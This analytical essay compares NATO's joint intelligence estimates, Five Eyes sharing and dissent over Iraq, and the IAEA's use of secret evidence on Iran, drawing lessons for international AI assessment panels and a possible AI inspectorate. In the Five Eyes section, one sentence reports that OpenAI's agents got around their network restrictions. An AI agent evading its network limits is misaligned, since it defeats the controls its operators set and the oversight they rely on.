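From the start, NATO's members agreed to keep intelligence a national responsibility. According to *NATO Intelligence* (Atkeson, 1984), an article in the CIA's in-house journal, this left the alliance with elaborate procedures for producing agreed papers in peacetime, but its commanders had almost no intelligence services of their own and could not be sure what they would receive in a war. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's top commander in Europe, said that 90 percent of his intelligence came from American sources. NATO officials without access to those sources were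 much less well informed than those with it.

Atkeson thought responsibility for the problem was unclear even in Washington. Some officials thought the Europeans should do more for themselves, while others suspected that closer links would expose America's most sensitive secrets. Atkeson wanted to put most American intelligence units in Europe under NATO's wartime command, which he described as a NATO takeover of American intelligence rather than the reverse. The CIA's journal classified his article as not for release to foreigners, so the allies he wanted to help could not read it. The public first saw it in 2022, with some passages blacked out.

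Under the rule of originator control, whoever supplies a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it. A service with an agent in a foreign ministry could lose that agent if a careless ally quoted the agent's report. Without the rule, many services would share nothing, but it also limits what an alliance can write.

If one member gives NATO's analysts a report that only ten countries may see, the analysts cannot include it in a text for all 32. If the report changes their judgment, they can either write the old one or write the new one without giving the reason. Originator control can also lead analysts to count the same information twice, when two members pass on reports from one source and both conceal where the information came from. Curveball's many reports had a similar effect in Washington before the Iraq war.

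NATO has created two bodies to ease these problems. The Intelligence Fusion Centre, at the Molesworth air base in eastern England, has combined reports from many countries for NATO's military commanders since 2006. It began as an American initiative under American command. Nearly all members joined, and a few outside countries have taken part in particular missions. The center's reports do not need the Military Committee's unanimous approval, so they can be produced faster than the 161 estimates, though members still decide what to send. According to *Intelligence sharing in NATO* (2017), the center could serve as a precedent for long-needed reform at NATO's headquarters in Brussels.

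NATO (2017) called its Joint Intelligence and Security Division the most significant reform in the history of allied intelligence. The division advises the alliance's political council and its Military Committee. NATO appointed its first head, the German diplomat Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, in October 2016. The NATO Defense College attributed the lack of intelligence sharing among allies to differing national interests, political distrust and the absence of a common view of the threat. A new division can't change any of these by itself. Spain and Estonia, for example, don't worry equally about Russia or North Africa.

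NATO decides by consensus. Officials often circulate a text and treat it as agreed if no government objects before a deadline. This saves time, but a government that stays silent may agree, may have doubts it thinks too small to raise, or may not have read the text closely.

### Three scales in one alliance

The allies also use probability words differently. NATO's doctrine has five terms, while Britain and the United States each have seven. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), published by the UK government, calls the British scale the Probability Yardstick and uses a separate framework for analysts' confidence. A NATO research group chaired by David Mandel, a Canadian psychologist, published a report in 2020 on how intelligence services communicate uncertainty, including the scales they use.

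| NATO | United Kingdom | United States (Directive 203) |
|---|---|---|
| highly unlikely: under 10% | remote chance: up to 5%; highly unlikely: 10–20% | almost no chance: 1–5%; very unlikely: 5–20% |
| unlikely: 10–40% | unlikely: 25–35% | unlikely: 20–45% |
| even chance: 40–60% | realistic possibility: 40–50% | roughly even chance: 45–55% |
| likely: 60–90% | likely or probable: 55–75% | likely: 55–80% |
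| highly likely: over 90% | highly likely: 80–90%; almost certain: 95% or more | very likely: 80–95%; almost certain: 95–99% |

An event with an 85 percent chance is "likely" in a NATO report, "highly likely" in a British one and "very likely" in an American one. A British officer who reads "likely" in the NATO report could reasonably think the chance is at most 75 percent. For an event with a 57 percent chance, NATO analysts write "even chance", while British and American analysts write "likely".

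The British scale leaves gaps between its ranges to discourage arguments about whether something is 79 or 80 percent likely. It has no term for exactly even odds. "Realistic possibility" covers 40 to 50 percent, but a reader without the table could easily take it to mean much less, as Kent's reader did with "serious possibility".

Even close allies who have shared intelligence for decades have not adopted one scale for expressing probability. A public AI report for 193 governments can't assume its readers will learn a new one. Mandel has argued for numerical probabilities, which would avoid the problem. Budescu has likewise advised printing the numbers in climate reports.

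### The winter of 2021–22

In the autumn of 2021 Russia was gathering troops near Ukraine, and American and British intelligence concluded that it was preparing a large invasion. In late October the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, sent Kyiv memos outlining their new assessments, according to NDTV's *Invasion They Saw Coming*. In November Avril Haines, then the US Director of National Intelligence, briefed NATO's ambassadors. Washington told its allies more than it usually would, but did not widely share how it knew. Bruno Kahl, head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, was in Kyiv for talks when Russia invaded on February 24, 2022, and had to leave by road.

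The Americans were less certain than many later accounts suggest. The Intercept (2022) reported that the CIA's classified assessments in December and January still held that Vladimir Putin had not decided to invade. An unnamed senior official thought he was keeping his options open. The agencies did not become convinced that he had decided until February. A French analyst who thought in December that Putin was undecided would have agreed with the CIA. The French and the Americans disagreed about how likely he was to invade.

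French and German officials doubted that Putin would invade Ukraine. HCSS's *Blinded By Bias* (2025) reports that France's military and foreign intelligence services remained skeptical, and that Robert Habeck, Germany's vice-chancellor, thought the BND had failed to convey how likely a full invasion was. Michaels writes in *Caught off guard* that BND officials blamed policymakers for not heeding their warnings. Outsiders cannot tell which side was right without the BND's reports. If a report used "likely" loosely, both sides could have sincerely believed they were right.

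The allies were looking at many of the same facts, since anyone could see Russia's buildup in commercial satellite images and on social media. But War on the Rocks points out that detecting forces is fairly easy, while judging intent requires analysts to look for steps an adversary would take only if it meant to attack. Tanks and tents alone are weak evidence of intent, because troops on exercise need them too.

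Analysts' prior beliefs made a large difference. After the invasion, General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* that the Americans had been right (The Washington Times, 2022). The French services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose two services agree that the buildup they see is five times as likely if Russia intends to invade as if it is bluffing. The service that finds an invasion irrational starts with a 10 percent chance and ends at about 36 percent. The service that thinks Putin may well do it starts at 50 percent and ends at about 83 percent. On the American scale, the first would now call an invasion "unlikely" and the second "very likely", based on the same evidence. Sharing more evidence of the same quality would narrow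 the gap only slowly. Asking each service for its starting estimate and its reasons would help more.

Past mistakes also influenced the allies' initial positions. Many Europeans remembered Iraq and had watched Kabul fall in August 2021 much sooner than Washington had expected. Some French officials thought American intelligence was open to political manipulation. President Emmanuel Macron relied on Putin's assurance that he would not start an escalation.

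The French were right about the cost of the war. American agencies misjudged the strength of both armies and expected Kyiv to fall quickly. An estimate that Russia would probably attack and would probably struggle would have combined the two views and been better than either. Their governments treated the disagreement as a choice between the two services, though each was partly right.

### What publication achieved

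From December 2021 the American and British governments published much of what they knew, including figures on Russian troops, the name of a Ukrainian politician whom Moscow was considering as a puppet leader, and a warning that Russia might fake a video of a Ukrainian attack. Jones (2026), in *Out of the Shadows*, describes the aim as deterring the invasion or at least disrupting it.

Publicly releasing intelligence about Russia's plans did not deter Putin from invading Ukraine. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, published by the British defense research institute RUSI as the invasion began, judged the assessments of Russian intentions largely correct but warned that releasing intelligence is not a strategy. It credited the warnings with exposing Russia's false pretexts. The warnings also gave willing allies time to plan sanctions and send weapons.

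Publishing the intelligence did not persuade the skeptics. Hvylya's *Don't Listen, It's Nonsense* quotes a senior Ukrainian official who recalled French and German leaders telling President Volodymyr Zelensky to ignore the British and American warnings. That is one person's recollection, but the French ambassador learned of the attack only when the missiles came. People could check the satellite pictures, but they still had to trust the Americans about Putin's intentions, as Powell's audience had been asked to do in 2003.

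If Putin had called off the invasion, critics would have called the public warnings a false alarm, even though the warnings might have been the reason he did so. A panel that warns of a danger from AI may face the same accusation if governments act on the warning and nothing happens.

### How much of this applies to AI

NATO's texts resemble public AI assessments because many governments need to use them. In the 161 estimates, the allies shared definitions and a table of numbers, then argued separately about what might happen. The Safety Report and the UN panel could make their assessments easier to use by doing the same with test results, and by agreeing on one definition of "loss of control" before they estimate anything. Where experts cannot agree on a forecast, governments would learn more from seeing their numbers side by side than from wording that everyone can accept.

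An AI panel modelled on NATO's system would also depend on a few dominant suppliers. Most of the alliance's intelligence came from one member, and much of what an AI panel needs to know is held inside a few companies. If those companies supplied data in confidence, they would keep control over its release, an arrangement known as originator control. The panel could then be unable to explain why it was worried. NATO's members can tolerate this because they can ask one another in private. Most of the 193 governments that read the UN panel's work cannot, and an open report gives them at least a chance to check it.

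The larger difference is who takes part. Allied officials wrote NATO's estimates, and the Soviet Union had no say in the count of its own divisions. The allies still had reasons to prefer some figures to others, because the figures affected each member's budget. The UN panel has American and Chinese members, whose governments regard each other as the main competitor in AI.

In 1973 NATO and its rivals in the Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna on reducing forces in central Europe. In 1976 the Warsaw Pact presented figures for its own troops there that were well over 100,000 lower than NATO's estimate. The two sides argued about the difference for years, and the talks ended in 1989 without a treaty.

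## Five Eyes: intelligence shared among five governments

The Five Eyes countries share intercepted communications with one another unless they have agreed on an exception. In NATO, by contrast, whoever supplies a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it.

The rule goes back to the UKUSA agreement, which Britain and the United States signed in March 1946. The agreement was still the foundation of their cooperation in 2010, when they published the early documents, according to *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), a press release from the NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to Statewatch's *National Archive publishes details of the 1946 UKUSA agreement for first time*.

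Britain and the United States promised an "unrestricted" exchange of the results of six kinds of work on foreign communications, from collecting messages to breaking codes and translating. Either party could exclude something only if the other agreed, and both intended to keep such exceptions to "the absolute minimum". By 1956 the directors of the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, could change several of the agreement's appendices between themselves, according to NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (2010).

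The agreement covers only signals intelligence, so each government is freer to hold back what its spies report. Members also don't have equal access. The United States restricted what it shared with New Zealand after New Zealand barred nuclear-armed ships from its ports, and in 2002 Canada still could not pass American material on to New Zealand.

Each country has its own assessment body. Britain has the Joint Intelligence Committee, Canada the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, New Zealand the National Assessments Bureau and the United States the National Intelligence Council. Australia had the Office of National Assessments (ONA), which became the Office of National Intelligence in 2018. Under ONA's founding law, nobody could direct its head to reach a particular conclusion. The five governments exchange many finished assessments, but they do not seem to have a regular joint estimate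 like NATO's 161 series, and on Iraq each government relied on its own assessments.

### Canada's answer on Iraq

Analysts in all five countries had largely the same information about Iraq in 2002, according to the NATO Association of Canada's *An Intelligence Success*. Its author, Alan Barnes, led Middle East analysis at the Canadian secretariat. The American agencies concluded with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Canada's secretariat disagreed, and Australia's two assessment agencies, ONA and the Defence Intelligence Organisation (DIO), came to disagree with each other.

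| Question | Canadian secretariat, August 2002 | DIO, October to December 2002 | ONA, from September 13, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | At most very small old stocks, probably unusable | Probably a limited stockpile, no known production | "Highly likely" to have them |
| Biological weapons | The hardest question; a smallpox threat unproven but possible | Retains agents, no specific evidence of new production | "Highly likely" to have them |
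| Nuclear program | Not convinced by the American evidence | No weapons; evidence of purchases "patchy and inconclusive" | No reason to think Saddam had given up his ambition |

The Canadians asked what other evidence they should be seeing if Iraq had a serious nuclear program. Such a program would need much more equipment and raw material than the scattered items Washington pointed to, and Iraq would have found it hard to hide all of it. Many American analysts also assumed Saddam would rebuild his weapons as soon as he could, while the Canadians thought he still wanted to but might have suspended the work. To them, a lack of evidence could therefore mean that Iraq had no active program, not only that it was hiding one well.

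Barnes is not a neutral witness, because he was the lead drafter of 21 of the secretariat's Iraq papers and supervised 20 others, according to a Canadian Press article on CKOM's website. The government has released only part of the papers, and he reconstructed some of their judgments from the memories of people who worked on them. But Prime Minister Jean Chrétien did refuse to join the war without the Security Council's approval, and he wrote in his memoirs that he had told Bush in September 2002 that the evidence was "very shaky". Tony Blair, the British prime minister, kept telling Chrétien that they got the same reports, according to Chrétien's foreign policy adviser, and seems to have thought that this should persuade him.

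The Canadian analysts faced no political pressure to support a war, but they did face pressure from officials who worried that disagreeing with Washington would damage a vital relationship and asked why anyone should believe a tiny secretariat over the whole American intelligence community.

### A dissent the allies did not see

Canada normally shares almost all its foreign and defence assessments with the other four countries, at least in part. But the secretariat marked its Iraq papers "Canadian Eyes Only" to avoid an uncomfortable disagreement with the Americans. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service, which leaned toward the American view, reported that Saddam seemed eager to acquire a nuclear weapons capability quickly. It withdrew the report after the secretariat objected, but Washington already had a copy.

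So the Americans received the Canadian paper that agreed with them and not the ones that disagreed. An official in Washington counting the allies who agreed would have wrongly included Canada. Canadian defence scientists later concluded that trailers the Americans took for mobile biological laboratories made hydrogen for weather balloons, and they restricted that paper to Canadians too.

Barnes also found that allied analysts and governments expressed more certainty to wider audiences. The analysts shared their doubts privately with Canadian colleagues and reached firmer but still qualified conclusions in secret papers, while their governments told the public that the evidence was conclusive. The CIA had dropped caveats from its white paper in the same way. The private doubts reassured the Canadians, but outsiders could not have known about them.

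Canadian officials were right to worry about the relationship. After Canada announced in early 2003 that it would not join the invasion of Iraq, the United States shared substantially less intelligence on Iraq with it. The Americans cut reports from human sources, while the volume of signals intelligence hardly changed. They reversed the cut some months later, once the faults in their prewar intelligence had become clearer. They seem to have kept to the written agreement and cut the more discretionary sharing.

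### Australia's two inquiries

Australia joined the invasion, and two official inquiries later asked whether its analysts had thought for themselves. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on ASIO, ASIS and DSD, which oversees those three intelligence services, published the first report, *Intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2003). About 97 percent of Australia's intelligence on Iraq came from partner agencies. The committee found it "impossible" to judge how independent the Australian assessments were, and thought that such heavy reliance on partners would make independence difficult. Australia's two assessment agencies, ONA and DIO, were still more moderate than their larger partners, DIO especially.

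The flow of reports was about ten times as large in the months before the war as in the first eight months of 2002. The share from sources with a record of reliability doubled from 11 to 22 percent, so the flow of reports from such sources grew about twentyfold. Despite this apparent improvement in the evidence, the picture the reports gave was still wrong, and the committee could not tell how many sources they came from.

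On September 12, 2002, ONA wrote that there was "no firm evidence" of new chemical or biological weapons production. The next day, in an unclassified compilation for ministers' speeches, it wrote that Iraq was "highly likely" to have chemical or biological weapons. ONA told the committee that the texts differed because the second was unclassified, but the committee was not convinced. The British government's public dossier might have explained the change, but ONA said it had not yet seen the dossier. The committee found no evidence of political pressure, but suspected that ONA had responded, at least unconsciously, to what the government wanted. By January 31, 2003, ONA wrote that Saddam "must have WMD", partly because Iraq was trying so hard to deceive the inspectors. DIO had the same information and did not draw that conclusion.

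The second inquiry, Flood's (2004) *Report of the Inquiry into Australian Intelligence Agencies*, was less critical, finding no "blind adherence" to American and British assessments and no evidence of politicization. Flood agreed that DIO's caution had proved justified, but dated the only significant difference between the agencies to late January 2003, more than four months later than the committee had. He had better access than the committee, which had received only selected extracts from ONA and DIO. But he had once run ONA, and the prime minister who had taken Australia to war appointed him. The committee was independent of the government, but ministers could vet its report, and a note in the report records that a minister had a quotation removed from the discussion of a dispute between American agencies.

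The two inquiries' findings can both be right. Nobody seems to have ordered the analysts to agree with Washington, but they had few ways to check what they received. Flood found that they had more difficulty challenging foreign material, which usually came with one of a few standard phrases about the source. He also regretted that ONA never coordinated a full National Assessment, which would have brought out more of the issues, but he doubted that a better process would have changed the main conclusion.

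Flood quoted Justice Robert Hope, whose inquiries in the 1970s and 1980s shaped Australia's agencies. Hope warned in 1977 that it would be "naïve" to expect allies to tell Australia everything they knew.

### Joint advice on AI

The five governments do publish joint texts on AI, but their cyber security agencies write them rather than their assessment bodies. One of the earliest came from a larger group, and two of the latest came from the five alone.

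| Text | Who signed | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, November 2023 | Agencies from 18 countries, led by Britain and the United States | Consider security from the design stage onward |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, April 2024 | Agencies of the five countries, including the FBI | Protect AI systems that someone else developed |
| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, May 2026 | Six agencies of the five countries | Limit what AI agents can damage |
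| Statement on frontier AI, June 2026 | Heads of the five countries' cyber agencies | Patch faster, replace old systems, prepare for incidents |

Non-members can therefore join. Germany, Japan, Nigeria and Singapore endorsed the 2023 guidelines, but China did not.

The NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the national cyber security centers of the other four countries signed the May 2026 guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026). Those four centers all belong to signals intelligence agencies, so five of the six signatories come from organizations that exchange secrets under UKUSA. The guidance is for organizations that design, develop, deploy and operate AI agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026).

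Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) says the 30-page text includes a broad list of risks. The text's central advice, quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, is that until security practices and tests mature, organizations "should assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly". It also advises them to put resilience and the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency. Kent's office similarly issued "intelligence assumptions for planning" on subjects it could not estimate. The agencies could advise people to prepare for agents misbehaving without agreeing on how often it happens. The advice was sensible, since within weeks OpenAI's agents were getting around their network restrictions.

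The June statement was closer to a forecast. The agency heads wrote that new models were "anticipated to exceed current industry expectations", according to Information Age's *Call to action*. In the passages that reporters quoted, the agencies did not say who anticipated this, gave no probability or confidence level, and named no test, incident or source. They may have relied on secret reports, private test results from developers, or only public evaluations.

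Journalists turned the agencies' vague wording into several different warnings. The agencies wrote that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", a statement about how quickly security plans go out of date. Computer Weekly's headline, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026), made this a prediction of attacks. ABA Banking Journal's *'Five Eyes' nations warn AI cybersecurity threats only months out* (2026) told bankers that organizations had only months to prepare. Information Age, however, reported that an attacker seemed to have already used an AI-developed exploit for an unknown flaw, according to Google's researchers.

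The agencies could have been more precise. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged on its own that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, which on the British scale means a probability of at least 95 percent. To make a joint judgment like this, the Five Eyes agencies would have had to agree on the probability and on a common scale, which they lack. The probability matters less for advice on patching, because a company should fix known flaws whether the chance of an AI-assisted attack is 20 percent or 90 percent, but a government needs it to decide whether to restrict a model.

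### Trust and dependence

The Five Eyes can share so much because they have worked together for eighty years and have mostly had the same adversaries. China is one of those adversaries, so it could not join a similar arrangement for AI. Nearly all the other governments that read the UN panel's reports would be left out too, because the exchange depends on a trust they don't share. Those governments would also have reason to doubt a Five Eyes judgment on Chinese models, however careful it was.

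Even the other Five Eyes members depend on the United States, the strongest of the five. Shortly before the June statement, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5, and required a license for non-Americans to use it, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. On its face the rule also covered citizens of the other four countries, and Anthropic withdrew the model entirely. A government that relies on American models for its evidence about AI could lose access for reasons unrelated to the quality of its analysis, and after 2003 it might also worry about losing access for disagreeing with the United States.

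An international panel could still borrow the practice of giving several teams the same material and letting each reach its own conclusion. This does not require secrecy. For example, a team that expects rapid progress in AI and a team that does not could assess the same test results separately, and the panel could publish both assessments. Canada's analysts assessed the same material as their allies separately in 2002, but the allies could not learn from their work because the Canadians did not share the papers.

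## The nuclear inspectorate and Iran: an international body that uses secret evidence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) receives secret intelligence from governments that do not trust one another with it, and reports its conclusions to all of them. Its Board of Governors has 35 member states, including the United States, Russia and China. The Board votes on what to do about a finding, but the agency's staff write the reports, and governments cannot edit them.

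The agency's main task comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under it, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and has accepted safeguards, the inspections and accounting rules meant to reveal whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to a bomb.

### How intelligence enters an inspection

The agency's statute asks each member state to share any information it thinks would help the agency. For decades this mattered little, because inspectors mostly counted the material that countries declared. That is how they missed Iraq's nuclear weapons program before 1991. In February 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency could seek additional information and ask to visit places that countries had not declared.

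North Korea tested this within a year. It claimed to have separated plutonium, a bomb material, only once, but the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. The United States supplied satellite photographs of two sites that seemed to contain undeclared waste, and the Board saw them in February 1993. The agency asked to inspect the sites, and North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. By themselves, the photographs would have been one government's accusation against an enemy, but they were more convincing because laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's claim.

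The agency still compares intelligence with its inspectors' measurements, the inspected country's declarations, and open sources such as commercial satellite images and scientific papers. Since 1997 countries have also been able to accept an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take swabs for traces of uranium. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and has applied it only for limited periods.

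Governments may give intelligence to inspectors, but inspectors are not supposed to give any back. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used an earlier UN inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. If an inspectorate trades what it sees for intelligence, states will soon stop letting its inspectors in.

### Documents that Iran could not copy

In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA documents that reportedly came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. The documents appeared to describe three projects: producing a uranium compound known as green salt, testing high explosives, and redesigning the nose of a missile, possibly to carry a nuclear warhead. The agency called these projects the "alleged studies".

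Iran dismissed the documents as forgeries, although it accepted that some of the names and places in them were real. It also complained that it could not examine the originals. In May 2008 the agency acknowledged that it had seen some documents but did not possess them. Because of originator control, it could not give Iran copies of this evidence.

Iran's objection was fair, though it would probably have objected whether or not the documents were genuine. The agency had exposed the forged Niger documents by comparing them with real letters, and Iran could not do the same with papers it had seen only in part. The suppliers also had a good reason to withhold the complete documents, because Iran might have used them to work out who had copied them.

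Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the agency until November 2009, had announced the Niger forgery himself and remained cautious about the Iranian papers. In September 2009 the press obtained an internal staff paper that concluded Iran knew enough to build a workable bomb. The agency responded that it had "no concrete proof" of a nuclear weapons program in Iran, past or present. A few weeks later ElBaradei told the Indian newspaper *The Hindu* that the agency was making no judgment on the alleged studies because it had serious questions about their authenticity. In his memoir, *The Age of Deception* (2011), he says that in 2009 Israel supplied documents about more recent weapons work, and that his technical experts doubted those too.

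Some of his staff were more convinced, but the agency had no rule for recording their disagreement. Diplomats and the public learned about it from leaks, while a dissenting American intelligence agency could have recorded its dissent in a footnote.

The American agencies had reached a firmer conclusion by then. In a November 2007 estimate, whose key judgments the government published, they judged with high confidence that Iran's military had been working on nuclear weapons and had stopped in the autumn of 2003. They had moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the work by mid-2007.

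### "Overall, credible"

ElBaradei's successor, the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano, published the evidence in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011). The report, dated November 8, went to the Board and the UN Security Council, and the Board released it to the public ten days later. In a passage that the United States Institute of Peace reproduces, the agency said it had assessed the information "carefully and critically" and found it "overall, credible". It concluded that Iran had done work relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device, that this work had been part of a structured program before the end of 2003, and that some of it might still be going on.

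The agency explained in an annex why it believed the documents. Its inspectors had collected "over a thousand pages" of them, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in beSpacific's *Report of IAEA on Implementation of NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011).

The agency argued that such a large and complex collection was unlikely to be a forgery. More than ten member states had also supplied information, including purchase, travel and financial records. A foreign explosives expert was said to have helped Iran, and the agency confirmed through three separate routes, including the man himself, that he was in the country from about 1996 to 2002. Iran had also admitted in 2008 to developing a type of fast detonator that can be used in a nuclear weapon, though it said the purpose was conventional.

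Confirming the expert's stay through three routes is much better evidence than the amount of material or the number of governments supplying it. Curveball's nearly 100 reports had shown that one liar can produce a large amount of material, and ten governments may be passing on reports from the same source. Robert Kelley, an American former senior inspector at the agency, objected that most of the evidence was old and that the report showed little about work after 2003.

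The agency also used "credible" to describe its information, but it did not estimate how likely it was that Iran was still working on a weapon. Its "may" could mean anything from a remote chance to a strong suspicion. The U.S. government praised the report as "authoritative" in its *U.S. Statement to the IAEA on the Application of Safeguards* (2011), while Iran rejected the report.

The agency does let the accused country reply publicly. In 2011 it circulated Iran's notes on an earlier report, and in 2016 Iran's response to the final assessment, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 7 January 2016 received from the Permanent Mission*. A country's reply is easier to interpret than a government's footnote in a supposedly joint text, because readers know the country is defending itself.

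### The file closes, then opens again

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The same day, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed on a timetable for settling the outstanding questions about the program. Iran gave written explanations, experts from both sides met, and the agency carried out checks at sites including the Parchin military complex, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues Regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

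Member states had reported that Iran built a large chamber for explosives tests at Parchin. Iran kept inspectors out for years while satellite images showed extensive work on the site. By the time the agency obtained samples, it could no longer establish what had happened there, but it did not accept Iran's explanation that the building had stored chemicals.

USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* quotes the agency's conclusion that the work had not gone beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and acquiring some relevant skills. Amano called the assessment "factual, technically sound and balanced", according to the IAEA. The Board then adopted a resolution on it, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* reported, and ended its consideration of the matter. The six powers had promised in July to propose such a resolution, five months before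 they knew what Amano would find. That promise settled what the Board would do with the findings, but there is no sign that it changed the findings themselves, which contradicted Iran's denials.

In 2018 Israel announced that its agents had taken a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The next day the IAEA restated its 2015 conclusions (IAEA, 2018), but it later examined the new material. Between 2019 and 2020 its inspectors took samples at three undeclared places and found traces of processed uranium at each. One was a warehouse that Israel's prime minister had publicly identified. Iran then had to explain the uranium, even though stolen documents can be forged and Israel had a clear interest in the result.

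On May 31, 2025, the agency gave the Board a comprehensive report that drew on all this work. Over 18 years, the judgments changed less than the political reaction to them did.

| Text | Work before the end of 2003 | Work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US estimate, 2007 | A military nuclear weapons program (high confidence) | Stopped in autumn 2003 (high confidence); not restarted by mid-2007 (moderate confidence) |
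| IAEA, 2011 | A structured program | Some activities may be continuing |
| IAEA, 2015 | A coordinated effort | Some activities; no credible sign of any after 2009 |
| IAEA, 2025 | An undeclared structured program, some of it with undeclared material | No credible sign of a continuing program of that kind |

The secret American estimate and the inspectors' reports therefore agree on the main point. The estimate gave its readers confidence levels, whereas the agency gave reasons and published its conclusion in the name of a body to which Iran belongs.

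### Non-compliance and war

On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. The Board cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities, but did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on June 22. Grossi, who now leads the agency, told CNN during the attacks that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. American intelligence agencies had told Congress much the same in March, and President Trump dismissed that judgment in June. Iranian officials accused the agency of providing a pretext for the war. The attackers had made their own plans and probably did not need a pretext, but the agency's technical finding about Iran's past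 cooperation became part of an argument for military action within hours.

*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, contains a Persian text of the agency's confidential report of November 13, 2026. According to the report, the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June 2025, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. On November 20, the day the Board passed another resolution, Iran declared that agreement over.

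A second war began on February 28, 2026, and attackers again hit nuclear sites. Inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power plant, in September. That month the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran's deputy foreign minister says inspectors cannot return to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

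The agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent on June 13, 2025, at 440.9 kilograms. It treats 25 kilograms of the bomb-usable type of uranium as roughly enough for one weapon, so the stock would supply about ten if Iran enriched it further. The estimate is now almost a year and a half old. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that they still do not know exactly where the plant is.

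The agency now writes that it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted no declared material, which careless readers may take to mean that Iran has diverted some. WHO's panel faced the same difficulty when it could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident in Wuhan, and in both cases someone is withholding the evidence.

### Treaty, access and material

The agency could use intelligence on Iran, rather than only collect accusations, because it had a treaty that Iran had signed, a right to ask for access, and material it could measure. The treaty obliged Iran to answer the agency's questions about suspected activity. Access let inspectors check the answers, and uranium leaves traces that are there whether or not anyone tells the truth.

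People have proposed a similar body for AI since at least May 2023, when three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced projects. This body would inspect systems, require audits and test whether projects above a certain size met safety standards. Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the idea the next month. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Bengio, Robert Trager and others, describes several possible bodies and assigns building scientific consensus to a different body from the one that sets standards and monitors compliance.

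It makes sense for an inspectorate to use secret evidence and for a scientific panel to avoid it. A panel whose members publish everything they rely on would lose much of its value if it began citing evidence that readers could not see. An inspectorate can keep secrets because governments have agreed in advance to let it.

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty that comes closest to the agency's use of intelligence. Under the treaty, a technical body would receive intelligence gathered by member states and could demand inspections of suspicious sites.

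No such treaty exists for AI. The UN panel covers only non-military uses and has no right to inspect anything, and most government testing of models depends on the developers' agreement. The nuclear treaty is also an awkward model because it exempts the strongest countries. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France kept their weapons and accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. An AI treaty would be of little use unless it bound the United States and China first.

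AI models are also harder to account for than uranium. If a plant receives 100 kilograms of uranium and can account for only 95, someone has to explain the other five. A company that secretly copies an AI model to another country still has the original, so an inventory would not reveal the copy. Computer chips are easier to count. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips used for training should occasionally store a snapshot of the model, so that inspectors could compare it with the developer's records. Governments would also have to track who owned the chips.

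This could show how much computing went into a model, but not what the model can do. The uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same from year to year, whereas developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. An AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each time it would have more sites to visit.

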